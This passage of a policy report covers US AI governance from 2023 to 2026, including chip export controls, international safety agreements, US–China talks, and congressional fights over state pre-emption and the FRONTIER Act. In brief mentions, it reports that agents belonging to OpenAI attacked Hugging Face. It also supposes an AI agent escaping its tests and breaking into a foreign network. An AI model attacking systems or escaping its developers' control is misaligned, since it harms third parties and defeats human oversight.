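5. Countries and companies that do have the chips will manage the risk well.

The first premise is true of whichever models are the most capable at a given time, but it becomes less true of any particular ability as methods improve. DeepSeek trained its efficient V3 model on only 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. This is better evidence of a gap in the first version of the controls, though critics took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

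The second premise was the strongest in 2025. Nvidia dominated the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made them, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. This control may not last, because an embargo gives Chinese companies a guaranteed market for their own chips. The control also depends on the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments continuing to cooperate.

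Enforcement is difficult because the chips are small, expensive and easy to resell. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), American prosecutors have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Buyers can also get around the controls by renting chips in another country, and Biden's rule on foreign customers of American clouds never took effect. But smuggling a few thousand chips is much easier than smuggling the hundred thousand a leading developer uses, so imperfect controls can still slow down a large training run.

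Chip export controls do much less against someone who wants one dangerous ability. That person can download an open-weight model and run it on a few chips, or distill a large model into a small one. The control on weights addressed only a third route, the transfer or theft of a closed model. The fourth premise is therefore much weaker when the concern is a pathogen than when it is a military project that needs to run thousands of copies of a model at once.

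The fifth premise connects chips to safety, and the events of 2026 count heavily against it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company that could buy chips legally, so no export control could have prevented the attack. The controls can keep the most powerful models in places where American or allied law applies, but that helps only if those countries then pass laws about the models, and Congress had not. A lead over China could also give American developers time to be careful, but the chip rules did not require them to use it that way.

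### Withdrawal, and sales to China

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the diffusion rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Steptoe, officials argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The complaint about diplomacy was fair, because many friendly countries were in the middle group. The bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). On 13 May Trump was in Saudi Arabia, where a state-backed company announced a large purchase of Nvidia chips.

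The older controls on China stayed in force, but Trump treated them as negotiable. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it agreed to allow them again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent going to the government. The H200 has the same performance score as the H100, which is more than three times Biden's limit and nearly seven times the H20's score.

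Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia won't buy from Huawei, its main Chinese rival. This is a serious argument, but it only works if China accepts that dependence, and Beijing had already discouraged its companies from buying the H20. The payments are harder to defend on security grounds, because paying the Treasury 25 percent does not reduce any help an H200 could give the Chinese military.

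In early December 2026 Washington still allowed H200 sales to China case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By then Congress was close to writing a limit of its own. Three bills had been candidates for the annual defense bill since July, when Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported:

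- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would make exporters fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location.
- The Match Act is aimed at chipmaking equipment, including ASML's.

A year earlier Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill. This time its position was much weaker. Senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December about the diversion of chips to China and a relationship with someone American officials allege is a Chinese spy, an allegation Huang disputes. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had reported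 in November that lawmakers expected the news to help the bills. On 9 December The Business Times reported that all three were in the House's final text and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

A statutory ban would be harder to trade away than Biden's rules were, because a president could not lift it alone. But its main prohibition covers Blackwell-level chips, so it would set the threshold well above Biden's.

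### What the agreements required

| Agreement | Who joined | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 governments published it for AI developers | Developers should test for risks, secure their models, report on them publicly and label AI-generated content |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | To cooperate on identifying risks and to meet again |
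| United Nations resolution, March 2024 | The General Assembly, without a vote | Nothing enforceable; it urges countries to promote safe AI and share its benefits |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks they could not reduce enough |
| Network of safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the European Union | To share research and work toward common tests |

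None of these agreements was a treaty. The Hiroshima code came out on the day Biden signed EO 14110, and its 11 actions resemble the White House commitments of that July. The code was voluntary, and companies had no common form for reporting whether they followed it until 2025.

The Bletchley Declaration may have mattered more, although it required even less. Its signatories, including China, agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which diplomats could afterwards treat as common ground. China also co-sponsored the American-drafted UN resolution, which attracted more than 120 sponsors partly because it left out military uses.

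The Seoul commitments were the most demanding. Each company agreed to define a level of risk it would consider intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not. This promise was much stronger than any in the White House commitments, which never required a company to stop. But each company set its own limit and judged its own models. The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed the deadline.

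The institutes met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. The network had no power over companies or its own members, but it could help the institutes run tests in the same way, which would make a result from Singapore more useful in London. The members tried this on an open-weight Llama model and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting, so the Biden administration had about two months left to chair the network.

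### Paris, twice

Some 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and warned European governments against excessive regulation. The statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, so the refusals to sign are limited evidence about safety. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, complained that the statement contained too little on national security.

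The institute network still exists but has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. American participation depends on the Commerce Department's testing center, which was having problems by late 2026.

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron gathered signatures in Paris for a declaration called the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The American government was on neither list, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were on both.

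Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover incidents before release like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

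Other promises have large exceptions. Companies will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, but the US federal government has set no binding ones for frontier models. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The wording was still changing on the day. Canada's copy names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the French text in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", the only item listed that would let outsiders check whether promises had been kept.

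That same month, Trump's attempt to upgrade an American-led AI alliance met European resistance (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

### Talks between the United States and China

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was not a treaty, and neither side could inspect the other's command systems. The affirmation required no new concession from Biden, since his national security framework had set the same limit for American agencies three weeks earlier, but China's written statement was new.

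Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. What they agreed is harder to establish.

| Subject | Where it appears | Written or spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | American and Chinese accounts | Written by both |
| A channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", September 2026 | White House statements | Written by the United States |
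| "Guardrails" for AI, November 2026 | Trump's remarks | Spoken, without details |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI, November 2026 | A television interview with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent | Spoken |

The White House published the American written account of the September meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The incident channel is the most useful item from either meeting. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's tests and broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick call could prevent a bad decision. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that China did not immediately comment on the White House statements. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was supposed to meet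 by November.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, and that the United States had tightened controls on chip exports just before the meeting. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). According to China's account, AI should always remain under human control.

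Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

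Taken literally, Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned a single decision, but it is also much vaguer. For example, some warships carry guns that can automatically detect and shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor would be too slow. A government could claim that a human was "involved" because someone switched the system on, or it could concede that the agreement bans a weapon its navy has used for decades. Until both governments write down what they agreed, the Lima statement is the firmest thing they have said to each other about AI and weapons.

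## The attempt to pass a general AI law, and the dispute over state laws

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, wanted a broad AI law with support from both parties. On 21 June 2023, five weeks after Sam Altman testified, he presented his SAFE Innovation framework. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability, and innovation was the fifth aim. The framework listed subjects for a future law but contained no rules, and it came with a plan for teaching senators enough to write one.

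### The closed forums

Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, because each senator gets about five minutes and often changes the subject. Instead, he and three other senators, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. More than 150 guests discussed topics including jobs, elections, copyright, liability and national security.

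The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. More than 60 senators attended, but they could only listen and submit written questions. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. The question was as easy as those the witnesses had faced in May, because agreeing did not commit anyone to a particular rule.

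Reporters and the public could not watch. Josh Hawley asked why Congress would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" and then close the meeting to the public, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar complaint. Schumer replied that people speak more frankly in private and that committees would continue to hold public hearings. He also published the guests' written statements.

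The reply is partly convincing, because senators who don't understand a subject may ask better questions without cameras. But prepared statements contain what a company most wants the public to read. In May, IBM's Christina Montgomery had given two different answers about a new agency depending on how a senator asked, and people know this only because the hearing was public.

After the last two forums, on 6 December, Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

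### The roadmap, the task force and the bills that stalled

The four senators published a roadmap on 15 May 2024 instead of a bill. Its firmest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense, a figure they took from an earlier national commission. Congress did not provide the money. On regulation, the roadmap mostly "encouraged" committees to consider issues. For example, it asked them to work out when the law should require testing before a model's release, a question the forums might have been expected to answer.

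Civil society groups published a "shadow report" complaining that the senators had put industry's wishes before the public's. A fairer criticism is that the senators avoided every choice that would have divided them. They had some excuse, since committees write most bills and 60 senators would have had to agree to pass one.

The House started later, in February 2024, when its leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu was co-chair. In a report published that December, the task force made 89 recommendations and favored small steps, sector by sector, over a general law. It described the options for dealing with state laws and recommended further study.

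Several AI bills did leave committee in 2024. On 31 July the Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of them, including:

- **The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act**, which John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced in November 2023. It would have made companies report on "high-impact" AI systems, and assess the risks of a narrower "critical-impact" class and certify that those systems met federal standards. The companies would have certified themselves.
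- **The Future of AI Innovation Act**, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute.
- **The TAKE IT DOWN Act**, the only well-known bill of the group to become law, in 2025.

The Senate Rules Committee had already approved three bills on AI in elections. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organizations asked Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year, but Congress did not.

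Timing partly explains why the bills failed. The Commerce Committee voted just before the August recess, three months before the election, and after Trump won, Republicans had little reason to accept a compromise in December when they could write their own bill in January. The closed forums had also taken up the autumn of 2023, when public attention to AI was high. But the bills might have stalled anyway, because they had neither an urgent deadline nor an organized group of victims like the one behind the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

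While Congress was studying AI, states legislated. By 2025 the main question in Washington was whether Congress should stop them.

### Floors and ceilings

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject, or regulate the subject itself so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state regulation.

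A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states demand more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require a higher wage. A federal *ceiling* stops states from going further. Since 1978, for instance, federal law has barred states from regulating airline fares, even if they think the federal rules are too weak.

A federal law can set a floor, which allows states to adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. If a federal law gave AI companies 72 hours to report a serious accident, California could require a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling, even if 72 hours proved dangerously slow. A *moratorium* bans state rules for a fixed period and need not come with any federal rule.

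### The case for one national rule

Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI is a national product, that differing state laws make it harder to build, that smaller companies suffer most, and that a federal standard can protect the public at least as well as state laws can. If these claims are all true, Congress should pre-empt state AI laws.

The claim that AI is a national product is sound for building models. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training affects users in Texas, who have no vote in California. The claim is much weaker for uses of AI. An employer in Denver who screens applicants with AI is acting locally, and states have long regulated employers. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, follows this distinction. It would make developers' duties a federal matter and leave uses, civil rights and general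 laws such as contract and fraud law to the states.

It is harder to show that state laws on frontier models conflict. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills across the states in 2025, but few concerned frontier models, and New York's law is close to California's. A company can usually obey both by following whichever is stricter. Supporters of federal preemption can fairly reply that 20 states might not write such compatible laws, and that reporting the same accident to 20 offices wastes time when engineers are trying to contain it.

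Ball's draft says the patchwork of state laws especially burdens startups and open-source developers. However, California's strictest duties apply only to large companies. The laws most likely to trouble a small business govern the *use* of AI, for example in hiring or lending, and the more moderate proposals would leave those laws in place. Protecting small companies would therefore justify much wider pre-emption than most people who make this argument now ask for.

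Whether federal rules would protect people as well as state laws do depends on what Congress writes. The federal government has classified knowledge and its own testers, which no state can match, but this is a much stronger reason to have federal rules than to forbid state ones. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for strong federal minimum standards and warned against trading good state laws for weaker federal ones. Barring states from setting stricter rules is especially risky in a field that changes this fast, because Congress might take years to correct a mistake that a state could fix in one legislative session.

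Pre-emption is therefore easiest to defend if it covers only how companies build and test frontier models, and if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state laws they replace.

### The moratorium and the vote of 99–1

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was part of Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like anything else, but the bill set no federal safety rules to replace the laws it blocked.

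Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement in the Senate but allows only provisions with a budgetary effect. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban on state AI laws as a condition on federal broadband money. Republican governors objected, as did attorneys general from both parties. Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children and on copying a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from such copying, withdrew from the deal within a day or so and moved to delete the ban. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to do so, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against.

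Opposition to pre-emption was less unanimous than the vote suggests. After the deal collapsed, supporters of the ban had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, the vote shows that a ban with nothing offered in return could not unite even the Republican majority.

### EO 14365 and the White House proposal

House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 with the annual defense bill and failed. Trump then signed EO 14365 on 11 December. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so this one puts pressure on states in other ways:

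1. The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department lists the state laws it considers too burdensome.
3. States with laws on that list risk losing some broadband money, and agencies look for similar conditions to attach to other grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard that would displace state ones, and the FTC explains when its own statute overrides a state law that requires changes to truthful AI output.
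5. The president's advisers draft a law for Congress.

Each of the first four measures has a legal weakness. The task force can argue that a state law burdens commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though nearly all the affected farms were outside California. Congress generally has to set the conditions on federal money. The two commissions can pre-empt state law only within the powers Congress gave them, and the laws granting those powers don't mention AI models.

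Trump's order did not stop California's SB 53 from taking effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within two weeks after he issued it. The threat of lawsuits and lost grants may still have discouraged other legislatures, but that would be hard to detect.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws that place undue burdens on AI, bar states from regulating model development, and create no new AI regulator. States would keep their laws on child protection, the location of data centers and their own use of AI. The proposal was more moderate than the 2025 ban because it included federal measures on subjects such as children and creators. It included little on the safety of frontier models, which was the subject of the state laws the White House most wanted to override.

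### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, but on 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a different proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left them free to regulate use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits.

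Trahan's office described this in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) as raising the best state rules to the national level. The description was largely accurate, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's requirements for safety plans closely followed the state laws. But the draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, said that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum, and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state.

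The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office sets out three tiers.

| Developer | Test, counted over three years | Duties |
|---|---|---|
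| Any frontier developer | None beyond the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety plan, register, and pass through a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also give a government-licensed verifier continuous access |

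The verifier would judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If the verifier found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with a right to a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

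The FRONTIER Act would therefore license the inspectors rather than the models. A company could release a model without permission, but officials could order it blocked before or after release. Under the bill, these orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have given Anthropic a hearing when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June 2026, unless officials had given a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign spies.

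Two details weaken the bill. A laboratory that spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no audit. And the new under secretary for AI security could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep building more capable models with less computation.

The pre-emption is much narrower than in June. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate hiring tools, protect children from chatbots and let people sue under general law. State attorneys general could also enforce parts of the federal act. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, though states could argue that the word "new" exempts existing laws. The summary gives no expiry date for the pre-emption, whereas Roll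 Call still described a three-year limit in September.

This came close to the exchange needed to make pre-emption defensible, and at least one critic, the consumer group Public Knowledge, endorsed the July bill after opposing the June draft, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, reports that Peters of California, one of the Democratic sponsors, preferred clear national standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". Other safety groups continued to object to any federal limit on how strict state laws could be.

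Obernolte also had a smaller bill to put the government's AI testing center into law. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The Senate in the autumn of 2026

By September Thune was majority leader and was working with Klobuchar and Cruz on a new accountability bill, but they had not released the text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reported that negotiators were considering a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. This draft may have been part of the same talks. A power to block releases would be much closer to the licensing idea of 2023 than anything in the original Thune–Klobuchar bill.

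Republican leaders disagreed about regulating AI. Thune said of rules for the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted companies to regulate themselves. Cruz hoped for a committee vote but wasn't sure Democrats would agree to one.

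Democrats were divided mainly over pre-emption. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, although some House Democrats disliked the bill's limits on states. Maria Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted independent testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In October she published her own framework of six principles.

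John Kennedy, who had asked the 2023 witnesses to write the rules for him, now had a bill for a "kill switch" that companies would control. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a wider AI law "would be impossible" before the elections, and Congress did not pass one by then.

### What carried over from 2023

Some of the 2026 proposals are plainly the old ones. Others only look like them.

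| Idea in 2023–2024 | Counterpart in 2026 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill | Their new bill | Strong; aides told Roll Call that it builds on the earlier one |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Bill of the same name, reintroduced in February | Strong; the same four senators lead it |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Bill of the same name, still at the first stage in August | Strong; Klobuchar sponsors both |
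| EO 14110's threshold of 10^26 operations | The FRONTIER Act's threshold | Good but indirect; the sponsors drew on state laws, and California's repeats the order's wording |
| Licenses for powerful models | The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | None beyond the resemblance |

The evidence for the second and third rows comes from *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation* (2026), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The idea behind the revived innovation act stayed the same, but the center it authorizes no longer has "safety" in its name, which shows how the politics had changed.

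Many of the lawmakers are the same too. Obernolte, who sat on the task force, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who also sat on the task force, is a cosponsor. Hawley, Blumenthal and Lieu are still promoting AI bills. But Gary Peters and Dick Durbin, who chaired Senate committees during the 2023 hearings, did not seek re-election in 2026.

### What the 2026 elections change

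Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Two weeks later, with some races undecided, they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm noted that candidates in both parties had campaigned on AI, especially on jobs, electricity bills and children.

The contest to lead the new Senate majority was also partly about AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for a "day-one plan" in a letter that his office (2026) published on 19 November. He proposed a select committee on AI and suggested considering a ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, answered with a plan for compulsory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris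 Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senate Democrats chose Schumer on 1 December (CBS News, 2026, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader*). Schumer, who held forums on AI in 2023, will again decide which bills reach the floor.

A bipartisan group of legislators also formed a caucus in November to work on AI safety bills (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

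The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce every unfinished bill. The most certain change is in oversight, because Democrats will chair the committees and can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican consent. WilmerHale expects them to ask about chip sales to China, the Pentagon's use of AI, and what has happened to the twice-renamed testing center. They could demand the results the administration has kept private.

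With 55 or 56 senators, Democrats would need four or five Republicans to end debate on a bill. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would then need 11 or 12 Republicans in the Senate and up to 34 in the House.

Of the things Trump wants from an AI law, pre-emption of state laws is the only one that requires Congress. It is therefore the most valuable concession Democrats can offer, but also the one that many of their own supporters most want them to refuse.

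## The revocation of Biden's order and the dispute over its effects

Republicans promised to revoke EO 14110 well before they had the power to do it. On 31 July 2024, Ted Cruz offered an amendment in the Senate Commerce Committee to rescind the order, and Democrats blocked it 14 to 12, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The party's platform that year pledged repeal on the grounds that the order stifled innovation, MeriTalk reported. Once Trump was president, he revoked the order with one line in a long list of revocations.

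### What happened on 20 and 23 January 2025

On 20 January, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked EO 14110, Biden's order on AI. It revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in total, according to the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). EO 14110 is listed between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening section of EO 14148 criticizes diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, and does not mention AI. Trump told the directors of two White House councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents.

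Three days later, in EO 14179, he gave the AI part of that work to three other officials: his science adviser, his national security adviser, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist he had made his special adviser for AI and crypto. They were to look for any action under Biden's order that might be an obstacle to "America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. If that would take time, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. The order set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results.

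Biden's order had also drawn on emergency powers over foreign transactions, so Trump notified Congress of the revocation on 17 March. His letter, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), states that the national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, remained in effect. A later president could therefore use the same powers to revive the checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers.

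Trump at first left in place two of Biden's last orders on AI and computer security. EO 14141, of 14 January 2025, offered federal land for AI data centers. EO 14144, signed two days later, was about cybersecurity and included some work on AI. Trump probably left them off his list of revoked orders deliberately, because the list includes EO 14143, a minor order on hiring former AmeriCorps volunteers. He amended the cybersecurity order in June 2025, in an order whose title begins "Sustaining Select Efforts". In July he revoked the data center order and replaced it with his own, which also offered federal land.

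Revoking an executive order does not withdraw guidance already published under it, because the two are separate legal acts. NIST published its guide to generative AI in July 2024 using powers that Congress had given it, and EO 14110 supplied only the instruction and the deadline. EO 14179 also provides for agencies to rescind work done under the earlier order, which would have been unnecessary if all that work had lapsed on 20 January.

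Unfinished work was much more vulnerable to the repeal than finished work. The rule requiring quarterly reports on large training runs was still a draft, and nobody in the new administration wanted to complete it. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the repeal "to some degree a symbolic first move", which is fair for the guidance but not for the reporting duty.

### Whether Biden's order held back innovation

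The charge against Biden's approach has roughly this form:

1. It imposed duties on AI companies.
2. The duties were costly.
3. They slowed development, or they signaled heavier rules to come.
4. Therefore Biden's approach held back American AI.

The Trump administration has criticized Biden's order both for its requirements and for the further regulation it seemed to signal. In January 2025, the administration said that the order had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies, according to Fortune (2025). In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The second claim is easier to defend, because the prospect of regulation can discourage investors even if the existing requirements are trivial.

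Biden's order did impose duties, but for AI developers these were limited to reports about very large models and computing clusters. Both sides have described the duties badly. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) defends Biden's policy as voluntary testing and leaves out the compulsory reports. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says the order asked developers to perform safety evaluations, when it only required them to report the results of any they had run.

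**The cost.** The Commerce Department expected the quarterly reports to take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. At a generous $300 an hour, that is

5,000 × $300 = $1.5 million

Stanford's AI Index put American private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, so the reports would have cost about $1 for every $73,000 invested. The agency that wanted the rule made the cost estimate, but even a cost ten times higher would have been small relative to that investment.

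Cruz gave no figures in his two statements that July, and his complaint was partly about a burden that is harder to measure. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, he attacks "supposedly-optional" guidance written by bureaucrats. He has a point, since a small company may feel obliged to follow a federal guide if its customers or insurers start asking about it. But the best-known guide, NIST's risk framework, rests on a law Congress passed during Trump's first term.

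**The effect on development.** American private investment in AI rose by 62 percent between 2023 and 2024, from $67.2 billion. In the 14 months after Biden signed the order, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all released much stronger models, and xAI built one of the world's largest computing clusters. But the number of notable American models in the Stanford index fell from 61 in 2023 to 40 in 2024. The order's reporting requirement is unlikely to have caused the drop, since it didn't apply to models below 10^26 operations and hardly any had reached that size.

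The order may still have had an effect, because a small drag on investment would be invisible in a boom this large. The effect of removing Biden's policies is just as hard to isolate. In June 2026 the White House credited Trump with "unleashing a new era of innovation" by removing them, but investment had already been rising fast before he did so.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, met Biden officials in May 2024. He found the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), and said they helped persuade him to endorse Trump. By his account, officials warned his team not to fund AI startups because the government meant to confine the technology to a few large companies under its control. Sacks promoted the claim again on 1 March 2026, days after Anthropic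 had refused the Pentagon's terms. He added that Anthropic had since hired the officials responsible, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site.

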